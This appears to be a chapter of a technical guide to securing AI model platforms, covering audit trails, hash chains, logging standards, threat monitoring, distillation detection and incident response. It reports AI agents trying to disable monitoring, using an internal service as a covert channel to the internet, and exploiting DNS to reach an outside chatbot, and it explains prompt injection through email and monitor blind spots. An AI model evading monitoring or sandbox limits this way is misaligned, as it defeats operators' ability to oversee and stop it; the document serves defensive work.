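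OpenAI requires an automated reviewer for all internal use of Codex, its coding tool, and has updated the reviewer to detect and block attempts to disable monitoring. It also plans to require a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the monitoring is adequate, for every category of workload, and to terminate workloads that fall short. The reviewer gives weaker protection than removing an agent's permission to disable monitoring, because it has to recognise every attempt, including those that look like ordinary maintenance. When an agent has legitimate work on monitoring code, an operator can let it propose a change, have a person review the change, and deploy it through an identity the agent cannot use.

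## Audit trails

An audit trail is a protected record of who did what to which asset and when. The operator needs one to find out afterwards who copied a model or switched off one of its filters, because people, programs and AI agents can all misuse the access their work requires.

### What an entry contains

Suppose Maya, the researcher, has approval to copy the weights of the claims assistant for an experiment. The platform could record the copy like this:

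| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Identity | Maya's own account, and the program she used |
| Role | Researcher, with temporary access until 09:20 |
| Action | Copied the weights file |
| Asset and version | Claims model 3.2, with the file's hash |
| Time | 1 December 2026, 09:05:12 UTC |
| Result | Succeeded, 140 GB copied to the research cluster |
| Approval | Request 418, approved by the release manager |

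Each log entry for access to a model file should include the file's hash, the amount of data transferred and the access request number. The hash identifies the exact file, even if someone later renames it. The amount of data shows whether the user copied the whole model or only opened the file. With the request number, an auditor can check that the approval covered this version. The platform should also record refused attempts, since twenty refusals followed by one success may mean that someone was trying to bypass the access controls.

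When an AI agent acts, the audit log entry needs to identify both the agent and the person who gave it the task. If the entry names only the person, an auditor might blame them for something the agent did after a prompt injection.

Login records alone are weak evidence, as the ByteDance dispute showed. Log entries that named each changed file and gave its hash before and after the change would have come much closer to settling what Tian Keyu did.

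### Which events matter most

If the platform logs every use of a credential, the insurer's assistant alone produces three million entries a day, nearly all of them routine. Five kinds of event need a fuller record because each can expose the model, change its behaviour or hide what happened.

| Event | Extra details to record | What an investigator can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Reading or exporting weights | Amount of data and destination | Whether a copy left the platform |
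| Changing a filter | Old and new settings | Which answers went out without the filter |
| Starting a training run | Datasets, code version and starting model | Where a backdoor could have entered |
| Elevating privileges | Reason, approver and expiry time | Who had administrator rights that day |
| Changing the logging | Old and new settings | Which period has no reliable record |

Log entries for reads of the model weights are the hardest to interpret, because the platform reads the weights whenever a serving machine starts. If eight machines restart every night, the log contains eight legitimate reads of 140 GB each night, and a ninth read by a thief looks the same unless the entry records the destination.

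The platform should send a record of any change to logging to another system before the change takes effect. Otherwise, whoever turns logging off can also delete the entry that recorded it.

### Clauses 5.1.5 and 5.2.7 of the ETSI specification

Two clauses of TS 104 033 cover logs. Clause 5.1.5 applies to the platform's own logs. Clause 5.2.7 describes a service that lets model providers, application providers and others store their AI-related logs on the platform.

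| Provision | Clause | Verb |
|---|---|---|
| Logs contain information about events that affect AI assets | 5.1.5 | Shall |
| The platform protects logs from unauthorised access | 5.1.5 | Shall |
| Nobody can modify log data after the platform records it | 5.1.5 | Should |
| The platform offers a protection service for AI-related logs | 5.2.7 | Shall |
| The service can restrict what each party does, administrators included | 5.2.7 | Shall |
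| The service prevents tampering and deletion, or makes changes detectable | 5.2.7 | Should |
| The service checks integrity cryptographically, and the platform sends alerts | 5.2.7 | Should |
| The service can securely transfer logs to a trusted third party | 5.2.7 | Should |
| The service backs up logs and can recover them | 5.2.7 | Should |

Clause 5.1.5 does not list the events to be logged, so a supplier could record the creation and deletion of models, leave out every read of the weights, and still argue that its platform conforms. The clause also permits a log that an authorised administrator can edit.

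Clause 5.2.7 is only slightly stricter about administrators. The log "protection service" must be able to restrict them, but ETSI does not require the operator to use that ability. Protection against tampering remains a recommendation, so a platform can conform even if the service neither prevents nor detects edits. According to a note in the clause, the service "should be a requirement" in data centres, but the clause already makes it mandatory for every platform. The note may be left over from an earlier draft, since ETSI revised the clause in January 2026.

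An operator that wants reliable evidence therefore has to treat the tamper-protection recommendations as requirements. A customer can ask in its contract that the operator do so.

### Hash chains

A hash chain makes edits detectable by linking each entry to the one before it. For every entry, the platform calculates:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), e(i))

Here e(i) is the entry, H is a hash function, and h(i) is the chain value that the platform stores with the entry. The first calculation uses an agreed starting value, h(0). Each chain value therefore depends on every entry up to that point.

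The table shows a chain of three entries. The values are invented and shortened; real ones typically have 64 characters. The last column contains the values an auditor would calculate if someone changed the second entry to "Maya views the model's description".

| Entry | Original text | Stored value | Recalculated after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| e(1) | 09:02 Release manager approves Maya's request | 7c1e | 7c1e |
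| e(2) | 09:05 Maya copies the weights | b350 | 2fa8 |
| e(3) | 09:20 Maya's access expires | 41d9 | e067 |

The auditor calculates 2fa8 for the second entry but finds b350 in the log, and so knows that something has changed. If the intruder also replaces b350 with 2fa8, the third value no longer matches, because the platform calculated 41d9 from b350. Deleting or moving the second entry causes the same mismatch.

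Anyone can calculate a hash, so an administrator who can write to the whole log can alter an entry and replace the stored hashes with recalculated ones. The altered log will then pass every internal check. Signing the hashes with a private key does not help if the administrator can use the key.

The defence is to keep a copy of the latest value, 41d9, on a system where the platform's administrators cannot change or delete anything. Another department or an outside company could run it. When the auditor recalculates the chain and gets e067 instead of 41d9, the mismatch reveals the edit. The copy also reveals whether entries have been removed from the end of the log. If the administrator removes the third entry, the first two still form a valid chain, but its last value is b350, which does not match the copy.

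The administrator can still rewrite entries made since the last hash was copied outside the system. At three million entries a day, hourly copying leaves up to 125,000 entries open to change, while copying every minute leaves about 2,100. A hash from a common function takes 32 bytes, so copying one every minute adds only about 46 KB a day.

A log can be incomplete even if its chain is valid. Someone who turns off logging, copies the weights and turns logging back on leaves no broken link. The operator can make such gaps visible by having each machine write an entry at fixed intervals, even when nothing happens.

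### Merkle trees

Checking a long chain means recalculating every value in it. As an alternative, ETSI described a Merkle tree in its 2023 report. The platform hashes each log file, combines the hashes in pairs, and repeats this until one value, the root, remains. For four files with hashes a, b, c and d:

root = H(H(a, b), H(c, d))

If the root hash matches the value the platform stored earlier, the files have the right content and order. If it does not, the auditor compares the hashes from the top down to find the altered file. With about a million files, the auditor can find a single altered file in 20 steps, provided the platform has kept reliable copies of the intermediate hashes.

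The report suggests protecting the stored value with a security chip or keeping it on a remote trusted server, but treats the choice as outside its scope. Yet this choice largely determines whether the tree can be used to detect a dishonest administrator.

ETSI's example has two other weaknesses. The platform converts incoming logs to a common format before it hashes them, so it cannot detect changes made before the logs arrived. The procedure also returns the files and the result "if verification succeeds" but has no step for a failed check, when an investigator would need the files most.

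### ISO/IEC 24970 and the AI Controls Matrix

ETSI refers readers to ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, for the meaning of "AI-related log". That standard was unfinished when ETSI published its specification. The draft was open for voting from 18 November 2025 to 10 February 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that it had reached the final-draft stage by 5 June 2026. CEN and CENELEC, the other two European standards organisations that the EU recognises, are adopting the text in Europe and listed 14 June 2027 as the European publication date.

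The 2025 draft defines an AI system log as information about a system's operation, behaviour, inputs, outputs or context. This definition is too broad to help an operator much in choosing what to record. Operators also have to consider risk when deciding which events to detect, which are relevant and which to log, and the system's documentation has to include a justification for the criteria. Two operators could therefore log quite different events, but an auditor could challenge their reasons.

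CEN-CENELEC's text groups the triggers for logging under operation, automated monitoring and human oversight. The headings include software errors, user requests, possible attacks, unwanted bias and gradual changes in a model's behaviour. They mostly concern the AI system rather than the platform it runs on. No heading mentions weight export or privilege elevation, so an operator would have to add these based on its own risk assessment.

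The draft is more useful on practical details. It recommends timestamping each event and, where technically feasible, recording events in the order they happened. The documentation must explain how accurate the timestamps are and what the system does when the log's memory is full. An operator could refuse to export weights if it cannot record the export, but keep answering customers and temporarily store the log entries for those requests elsewhere. Refusing all requests would let an attacker shut down the service by filling the log.

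The AI Controls Matrix has a logging and monitoring domain that builds on the alliance's older Cloud Controls Matrix. The older matrix includes controls on reliable clocks, log retention, access to logs, and protection of records from modification and deletion. Another of its controls makes the logging system read-only even for privileged users and requires separation of duties for disabling it. This control is considerably stronger than ETSI's clauses, although the alliance's break-glass procedure for modifying logs weakens it.

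The matrix also calls for an independent audit at least once a year. For these audits, the Cloud Security Alliance recommends collecting logs of requests to the model along with its documentation, training datasets and security settings. The evidence should let auditors trace a deployed system to its model version and training data. Auditors can do this from the logs only if each entry records the model version, which links the entry to the model bill of materials.

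### The EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes, and monitor the system in use. Articles 19 and 26 require the system's provider and the organisation that uses it to retain the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

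These duties would not cover every model on a platform. The Act lists risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance as high-risk, but not claims handling. If the insurer used its model to set health premiums, it would need six months of logs, some of which might be on the operator's machines. The insurer should settle access to those logs in its contract with the operator, because a company that only hosts the model may be neither the system's provider nor its user under the Act.

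The Act originally applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them because the supporting standards were late. For uses such as insurance pricing, the duties would then apply from December 2027 at the latest.

One of those standards is prEN 18229-1, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), which was still a draft when CEN and CENELEC submitted it to their members for comment in May 2026. VDE, a German technical association, says it covers which events to log, logging for monitoring after a system goes on sale, and special rules for remote biometric identification. It refers to ISO/IEC 24970. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, following a finished standard gives a company a legal presumption that it complies with the Act only after the Commission has reviewed the standard and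 cited it in the EU's Official Journal.

Six months may be too short a retention period for security investigations. The Anthropic incident that came to light in August 2026 dated from January, so the company would probably have missed it if it had deleted its records after six months.

### The exposed DeepSeek database

Longer retention also gives an intruder more to steal. In January 2025, researchers at Wiz examined the public addresses of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. They identified about 30 subdomains, most of which looked harmless. They also checked network ports that websites don't normally use, and found an open database within minutes of starting.

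The database required no password, and the researchers could send it commands from an ordinary browser. They listed its tables and found one, log_stream, with more than a million log entries dating from 6 January. The entries included users' chats, API keys and details of DeepSeek's internal systems, all in plain text.

Wiz only listed the database's contents and reported the problem to DeepSeek, which quickly secured the database. Wiz announced the discovery on 29 January, according to *DeepSeek Locked Down Public Database Access That Exposed Chat History* (Crouse, 2025).

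The keys could have made the exposure much worse, because an attacker might have used them to enter other systems. Wiz also warned that, depending on the database's settings, an attacker might have been able to read passwords and files from the server.

A password would have stopped outsiders from reading the logs in DeepSeek's exposed database, and ETSI's mandatory rule against unauthorised access to logs covers this failure. A hash chain would not have stopped them, because it only detects changes. Anyone who found the database also had full control over it and could have altered or deleted entries, so DeepSeek would have needed connection records stored elsewhere to find out whether someone had got in before Wiz.

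### Evidence and privacy in prompt logs

The text of prompts and answers is often the best evidence of what went wrong. If a customer complains that the claims assistant gave false advice, the insurer needs the conversation. Investigators also need prompts to recognise an attempt to copy the model or extract its training data. But customers' prompts also describe illnesses, accidents and family disputes, which any employee or intruder with access to the log can read.

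Redaction software replaces personal details, such as names and policy numbers, with neutral labels before the platform writes the log entry. It will miss some details. If each of a million daily questions contains one personal detail and the software catches 99% of them, 10,000 still enter the log every day. Redaction can also destroy evidence, because investigators may need the exact wording to reproduce a fault. The platform should always remove passwords and keys, which have almost no value as evidence. Doing this reliably would have kept DeepSeek's keys out of its log.

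To keep the full text but restrict who can read it, the platform encrypts each conversation with a different key and stores the keys in another system. Security staff can still see who made a request, when, and to which model, but they need a second person to release the key before they can read the conversation. An intruder who copies only the log database cannot read the conversations, unless the operator keeps the keys there too.

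Deleting a customer's prompt from a hash-chained log would break the chain. With separate keys, the platform can instead put the hash of the encrypted prompt in the chain, then later destroy the key and leave the entry in place. Nobody can then read the prompt, and the chain remains valid. The hash should not come from the plain text, because someone could guess a short prompt, hash the guess and compare the results.

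Short retention limits how much an intruder can find at once. At a million conversations a day, a 30-day log contains 30 million conversations, 84% fewer than the roughly 183 million in a six-month log. But the operator also loses the conversations behind any problem that takes longer than the retention period to surface. It can reduce this loss by keeping selected conversations longer once a complaint or investigation begins.

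The operator can set different retention periods for different records. Records of exported weights, changed filters and elevated privileges are few and reveal little about customers, so the operator could keep them for two years and delete ordinary conversations after 30 days. For a high-risk system under the EU AI Act, it would first have to decide whether conversations are among the logs it must keep for six months. Article 12 refers to events but does not specify whether an event includes the full text of a prompt.

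## Threat monitoring

With threat monitoring, the operator tries to notice an attack while there is still time to stop it, whereas an audit trail helps investigators find out what happened afterward. Software collects readings from the machines and records of what people and programs do, searches them for signs of an attack, and alerts the security staff.

Monitoring software can search for threats in two ways. Intrusion detection mostly looks for known attacks, such as the network traffic that a particular hacking tool produces. Anomaly detection compares current activity with a baseline of normal activity and flags large differences. It can reveal a new kind of attack, but it also flags unfamiliar but legitimate activity, such as a customer's first large job.

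### Signals at each layer

The table gives an example for each layer of the platform that hosts the insurer's claims assistant.

| Layer | Signal | Possible attack | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | High power use with no job scheduled | Someone is stealing computing time | Faulty sensor |
| Operating system | A shared program file changes | Sabotage or malicious software | Unrecorded update |
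| Containers | A container tries to read files outside its own storage | An attempt to reach another tenant's data | Wrong setting |
| Network | 140 GB goes to an unknown address | Theft of the weights | Backup to a new site |
| Accounts | An administrator logs in at 3 a.m. from a new place | Stolen password | Engineer on call while travelling |
| Model inputs | Thousands of variations on one prompt | Copying of the model | Customer processing a batch of documents |
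| Model outputs | Answers contain strangers' personal details | Extraction of training data | Invented details that look real |

Whether a signal stands out depends on the baseline. A thief who copied the 140 GB of weights over 30 days would send about 4.7 GB a day, or 54 KB a second, which nobody would notice in the traffic of a whole data centre. But if the assistant's million daily answers average 2 KB each, its machines normally send about 2 GB a day, and the theft would more than triple that. The operator would see this increase only if it kept a separate baseline for each service.

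ETSI's platform specification, TS 104 033, recommends monitoring the temperature and power of accelerators, mainly to prevent faults. In an informative annex, a hardware module sends its alerts to a system module, which also monitors the operating system and assesses whether the platform is under attack. Combining hardware alerts with operating system data makes sense because a high power reading alone could come from a faulty sensor, but if an unknown program is also running, it suggests that someone is using the chips without permission.

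All of this depends on logs that an intruder cannot edit and monitors that the monitored programs cannot switch off.

### Clause 5.1.6 of the ETSI specification

Clause 5.1.6, "Secure response", has three recommendations for the platform:

- Detect abnormal traffic on its network interfaces and control it.
- Detect network attacks "at the initial stage" and support a response.
- Detect anomalies in the operating system, including key files, processes, containers, and user, privileged and root accounts.

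The specification requires detection only in clause 5.2.5, on resuming interrupted training, where the platform must detect abnormalities in chips, servers and the network. A platform that only serves models could therefore conform without monitoring for attacks.

The clause does not define an anomaly or set a time limit for noticing one. The intruder at Hugging Face averaged about 160 actions an hour, so even a one-hour delay can be harmful. Detection also depends on what the monitor compares. Comparing file hashes would have caught the tampering alleged in the ByteDance case, which a check of dates alone would have missed.

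RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* go slightly further by asking operators to block suspicious inbound and outbound traffic automatically. However, RAND lists this control only for models that an organisation uses internally. For products that outsiders use, it lists a more general control, monitoring for unauthorised access and misuse, which it says can reduce the risk of model extraction.

### Inference attack detection

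An inference attack works by querying a running model, for example to copy it or extract its training data, so the attacker doesn't need to break into the platform. In clause 5.2.6, ETSI recommends a service that detects these attacks. The service should cover model stealing and adversarial samples, which are inputs altered to make a model give a wrong answer. It should also cover energy and latency attacks, whose inputs make the model use excessive power or time.

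ETSI's 2023 report describes how such a detector could work:

1. The application's gateway, which receives users' requests, sends the detector each request with the user's identity, the time and the network address.
2. A detection model estimates how likely it is that the request is an attack.
3. A policy module combines this estimate with predefined rules to reach a decision.
4. The detector tells the gateway whether the request is malicious or benign. For an adversarial sample, it may also indicate which part looks altered and how confident it is.
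5. The gateway decides what to do with the request.

In direct deployment, the gateway holds each request until the detector has cleared it. This stops more attacks but makes every user wait for the check. In bypass deployment, the request goes to the model at once, and the gateway uses the detector's result to decide how to treat later requests. Bypass is reasonable against someone who needs thousands of answers to copy a model, but it responds too late if a single request can make an agent pay a fraudulent claim.

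The detector should work with any model without access to the model's internal calculations. This is practical on a platform with many tenants, but the detector cannot use signs of an attack that appear only inside the model.

The design also does not cover the model's outputs. Clause 5.2.6 recommends checking answers for sensitive data, but the interface in the 2023 report passes only the request to the detector, and the 2026 annex describes an engine that analyses only requests and their samples. To catch leaked training data, an operator would have to send the answers to the detector too.

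ETSI also relies on this service to meet a provision of EN 304 223 on detecting sudden or gradual changes in a system's behaviour, which is a different task from detecting malicious requests. If a faulty upgrade makes the claims assistant reject valid claims, the customers' requests are still benign, so a detector that checks only requests would miss the fault.

### Monitoring under GB/T 45654-2025

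China's standard on generative AI services is stricter because its monitoring provisions use "shall". In CSET's translation, providers must continuously monitor model inputs to prevent injection attacks, data theft and adversarial attacks. They must also have methods for regular monitoring and evaluation, and promptly deal with the safety problems they find this way.

A separate clause covers users who enter illegal or "unhealthy" information. Providers detect it with keywords, classification models or other means, and suspend service to users who enter it repeatedly or reach a set number of cases in a day. The provider chooses the number and has to announce the rule to users. If it also announces the number, an attacker knows how many attempts each account has. The rule also would not catch someone copying a model by asking it harmless questions about insurance or programming.

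Providers need monitoring staff in proportion to the size of the service. Their duties under the standard include following national policy and analysing complaints, so they may have little training in recognising a cyberattack.

Assessors check the monitoring provisions by reviewing documents, detection plans and logs. The reference method includes no test attack and sets no minimum detection rate, although the standard sets a 90% pass rate for a model's answers. A provider with good documentation could therefore pass even if its detector works poorly.

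### Copying a model through its interface

Someone can copy much of a model's ability without obtaining its weights. They send the model many prompts, save the answers and train another model on them, which is called distillation. Developers often distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, but they object when a competitor does it through their interface in breach of their terms of use.

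OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reported distillation attacks in February 2026, according to Lawfare. Google's case involved 100,000 queries to Gemini. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the most detail. It attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude models to three Chinese developers, which it says used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Developer | Exchanges | Main targets | Evidence that Anthropic cites |
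|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers | Request metadata traced to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, computer vision | Metadata matching senior staff's public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use | Metadata, infrastructure, timing that matched its product plans |

A single distillation request can look harmless. One of Anthropic's examples asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Such a request becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. Some requests are more revealing, such as DeepSeek's prompts asking Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which produces material for training another model to reason.

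Repetition alone is a weak signal because legitimate use is also repetitive. The insurer's assistant sends the model the same instructions with each of its million daily questions, and a company that summarises contracts does much the same. A detector also has to check whether the prompts systematically cover a skill that would be valuable in training, and whether the accounts sending them are connected.

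Spreading the queries over many accounts hides the volume. Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is about 670 each, or about 11 a day if every account was active for two months, which is ordinary use. A per-account request limit would not have caught this, and banning one account would barely have slowed it. The same would apply to a smaller target, such as the insurer's assistant. Sending it 100,000 questions from 1,000 accounts over 30 days would take only about three questions per account a day and add about 0.3% to its traffic.

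Many of the accounts belong to commercial proxy services that resell access to the models. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. An account in such a network may look normal because much of its traffic is normal.

Payment methods and request patterns can link accounts run by the same operator. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times. Changes in traffic can also help identify a campaign. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to it within 24 hours. Anthropic has built tools to detect coordinated accounts and requests for a model's reasoning, but it has not published how many campaigns these tools miss or how many legitimate customers they flag.

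### The US accusation and the Chinese reply

On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of large-scale distillation. According to their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the companies extracted billions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) from American models, probably with the Chinese government's awareness.

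The companies allegedly sent requests through the developers' own interfaces, cloud providers, resellers that hide information about the user, and a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations". When a provider blocked one route, the companies' software switched to another. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* adds that a central system chose the routes, partly by price, and removed identifying metadata.

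The agencies advise developers to look for accounts that use far more than their subscription would suggest, new accounts that immediately use the maximum allowed, and individual accounts with as much traffic as a large company. They also recommend that model developers, cloud platforms and resellers compare their records, because each may see only a small part of a campaign.

China rejected the accusation the next day. A commerce ministry spokesperson called it groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers worldwide use, including American ones (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run Global Times). The foreign ministry urged the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations" (ABC News, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*).

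The two sides agree that distillation is a standard technique, and Anthropic also calls it legitimate. The dispute is over whether these companies used fraudulent accounts and evaded access restrictions. Outsiders cannot easily check this because the evidence is in the American developers' private logs. The advisory also says DeepSeek distilled Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release that model until September 2025.

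The agencies call distillation the core of the companies' strategy. The published figures show large campaigns, but not how much those campaigns contributed to any Chinese model's ability. An operator can enforce its terms without knowing this, but it needs good evidence before it closes a customer's account.

### False alarms

Some attacks are so rare that even an accurate detector is wrong most of the time. Suppose a platform receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are attacks. Its detector catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary requests:

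- True alarms: 100 × 0.99 = 99
- False alarms: 9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000
- Share of alarms that are real: 99 ÷ (99 + 10,000) ≈ 1%

At five minutes per alarm, reviewing every alarm would take about 840 hours a day, or 105 people working eight-hour shifts. Staff will probably soon start dismissing alarms without reading them. In direct deployment, the gateway would also block about 10,000 legitimate requests a day.

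In the example, a detector that caught every attack would add only one true alarm. Reducing false alarms helps far more. For half the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one ordinary request in 100,000, a hundredth of the example's rate.

The agencies also recommend that developers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, and the same arithmetic applies. If only 1% of alarms are real and the platform alters an answer after each one, 99 in 100 altered answers go to legitimate customers. Unlike customers whose requests the platform blocks, these customers may never find out that the platform interfered.

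### Combining signals and scoring accounts

A second check can remove most false alarms. Suppose the platform checks each flagged request for signs of a suspicious account, such as a recent registration or an unusual network address, and this check confirms 90% of the attacks and 1% of the false alarms. About 89 true alarms and 100 false ones remain, so 47% are real, and two people can review them. However, the platform now misses 11 attacks a day instead of one.

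The calculation assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If the second check wrongly confirmed half the false alarms because it reacted to the same unusual wording, 5,000 false alarms would remain and fewer than 2% of the remaining alarms would be real. The checks should therefore use different kinds of evidence. In ETSI's annex, the inference attack detector has no connection to the platform's other security modules, so an operator would have to build one.

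The platform can also count flags per account and raise an alarm only when an account reaches a threshold. Suppose the 10 million requests come from 100,000 accounts that send 100 each, and the threshold is five flags a day. An ordinary account averages 0.1 flags. The chance that it reaches five is about 7 in 100 million, so the platform would raise roughly one false alarm every five months. If all 100 attacks came from one account, it would receive about 99 flags and be easy to find.

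False alarms are more common in practice because they cluster. For example, a security researcher who asks about malicious software all day may reach five flags by noon.

An attacker can defeat the threshold by using 100 accounts and sending one attack and 99 ordinary requests from each. Each account then typically has a single flag, and about 9,500 innocent accounts also receive at least one flag on a normal day.

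Counting flags across linked accounts makes the attacker detectable again. A random group of 100 ordinary accounts would receive about 10 flags a day in total, while the attacker's 100 accounts would receive about 109. This method works only if the platform can tell which accounts belong together. A shared payment card or network address is useful evidence, but employees of one company often share both, and transfer stations can hide them.

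Unlike these rare attacks, a distillation campaign may involve millions of requests. Each request is harmless on its own, so a detector that examines them one at a time might miss nearly all of them. The operator therefore has to compare requests across accounts from the start.

### Monitoring the whole application

A detector at the gateway checks what a user asks, but an AI agent also reads documents, emails and tool outputs. In *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that operators should monitor the whole application, not just the model. They expect some attacks to succeed however good the model becomes, because its behaviour varies and nobody can fully verify it. They therefore want these applications to have something like endpoint detection and response, the continuous monitoring that security teams already use on ordinary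 computers.

The paper divides an application's work into eight stages, from the user's prompt to the final answer, and sorts threats into 14 categories, including prompt injection, model theft and leaks between users. It identifies evidence to record for each kind of attack. In one example, an agent searches a user's email and finds a message containing an instruction to delete a project folder. A detector that checked only the user's harmless request would miss the attack.

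Zhang and colleagues suggest checking whether a tool's reply has the expected format and length, and whether text that should contain only data includes an instruction. They also suggest recording where the reply appears in the prompt, because models are more likely to follow text near the end. For retrieved documents, a monitor can check the source and look for unexpected changes. It can also compare the text with a cleaned-up version to find invisible characters that might hide words from a filter.

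Many of these signals have innocent causes. Ordinary emails often contain instructions, such as "please call me", so a detector that flagged every instruction would again produce too many false alarms. The position paper argues for this kind of monitoring but doesn't show how well it works. It also doesn't cover attacks during training or ordinary software flaws, which the operator has to monitor in other ways.

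Closed services make it harder to see the whole application. If the insurer rents a model through an interface, it can record its own prompts, documents and tool replies but cannot see whether someone has tampered with the model on the operator's machines. The operator can check the machines and compare accounts but may not know where a retrieved document came from or what the agent did with the answer. The insurer's contract could settle which signals each side collects and how quickly it passes on warnings.

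### Detection in operation

Detection can vary widely between organisations. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) reports on CISA red teams, which attack organisations with their permission to test their defences. They gained domain-level control, meaning control of the system that manages accounts and computers, at two critical infrastructure organisations. According to Paganini's *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (2026), one security team detected and contained the initial intrusion, isolating machines within minutes, while the other never noticed the breach. The team that responded still did not prevent the full compromise. Two organisations are too few to estimate a detection rate, and neither test was of an AI platform.

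Even a deliberate search of old records can miss incidents. Anthropic's first search for cases in which its models had entered real systems missed one of the four, although the company knew what it was looking for.

An operator can estimate its false alarm rate by having staff check a random sample of alarms. Missed attacks are harder to count because nobody knows they happened, so the operator can stage attacks, without telling the staff who watch the alarms, and count how many the staff notice. If the staff catch all of 100 staged attacks, the operator can be 95% confident that they miss fewer than about 3% of attacks of the same kind.

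## Emergency response and recovery

When an alarm turns out to be a real attack, the operator has to stop the attacker, find out what they did, and restore the platform to a trusted state. Much of this work is the same on any computer system, but on a large-model platform a single stolen file can contain the whole product, and an attacker can leave harmful changes in places ordinary recovery doesn't cover, such as a training checkpoint or the notes an AI agent keeps between conversations.

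### A leaked credential, step by step

An engineer working as a platform operator has pasted an access token into a script, and an intruder finds it. At 02:00 the intruder uses the token to start a new serving machine, which decrypts the weights of the insurer's claims assistant to run them. The intruder then begins copying the weights to an outside address. The table shows one way to divide the decisions that follow.

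| Time | Step | Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02:04 | Detection | Whether to open an incident | Security analyst on call |
| 02:10 | Triage | How serious it is | Incident lead |
| 02:12 | Containment | What to block, cancel and isolate | Incident lead, without further approval |
| 02:40 | Evidence | What to preserve before anyone repairs anything | Security auditor |
| 05:00 | Notification | Which authorities and customers to tell | Head of legal, advised by the incident lead |
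| Wednesday | Recovery | What to restore and when to reopen | Release manager, and the insurer for its own data |
| Two weeks later | Review | What to change | A manager from outside the response team |

Containing a break-in within twelve minutes would be quick, but may still be too slow. A connection of one gigabit per second can transfer the 140 GB of weights in about 19 minutes, so by 02:12 the intruder has about 90 GB, which is probably too little to run the model. At ten gigabits per second, the copy would have finished before the alarm. The platform therefore has to block large, unexpected transfers automatically, without waiting for staff to respond.

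In triage, the incident lead needs to know what the compromised token permits, whether anyone is still using it, and whether the intruder changed anything or only read data. The first sign of an attack can look like an ordinary fault. In the July 2026 intrusion that reached Hugging Face, OpenAI's models used an internal service for software packages as a message board and as a route to the internet. That service became unstable and stopped on 4 July, but OpenAI did not treat the problem as a security incident until the next day, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

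OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets out a default for doubtful cases. The safety, security and research teams are alerted to a likely breach of a critical security boundary, and they are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This deadline prevents the activity from continuing through a long debate. On a platform where 99 in 100 alarms are false, applying the rule to every alarm would be unworkable, so it makes sense to reserve it for the most serious ones.

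To contain the intrusion, the incident lead first blocks the connection, then cancels the token, its open sessions and any credentials the intruder created with it. The machine should be cut off from the network but left on, because the intruder's programs may exist only in its memory. The intruder has decrypted weights, which the operator cannot recall. Destroying the model's encryption key would have helped if the intruder had taken only the encrypted file.

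The insurer may want the assistant to keep answering customers, since theft alone does not make its answers wrong. Continuing is riskier if the token also allows changes to the assistant's filters. Because the insurer's managers are also asleep, the contract should let the incident lead stop the service without waiting for the insurer's consent.

### Halt orders

A halt order tells the platform to stop a job immediately. OpenAI needed one on 20 September 2026, when an agent working on a training task exploited a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses, to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞's account of OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, monitoring detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began checking it three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. If this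 was a highest-priority alert, the teams took far longer than the 30 minutes OpenAI had set in August.

OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It investigated the cause and added blocks in two independent layers. This was its second broad pause in three months. After the July intrusion, it had stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It had also suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.

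On 9 November the company described a faster way to stop individual jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* presents a central system that tracks every research job that uses a model and can halt a job's output within 35 seconds. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains the process:

1. The monitoring system sends the job's identifier to Control Room, which marks the job as stopped.
2. The next time the job requests output from a model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
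3. The software finds that the job has lost permission and refuses the request.

The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache of recent permission checks. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay. The software that runs the model performs the check, so a halt works even if the researcher's own program has no stop function.

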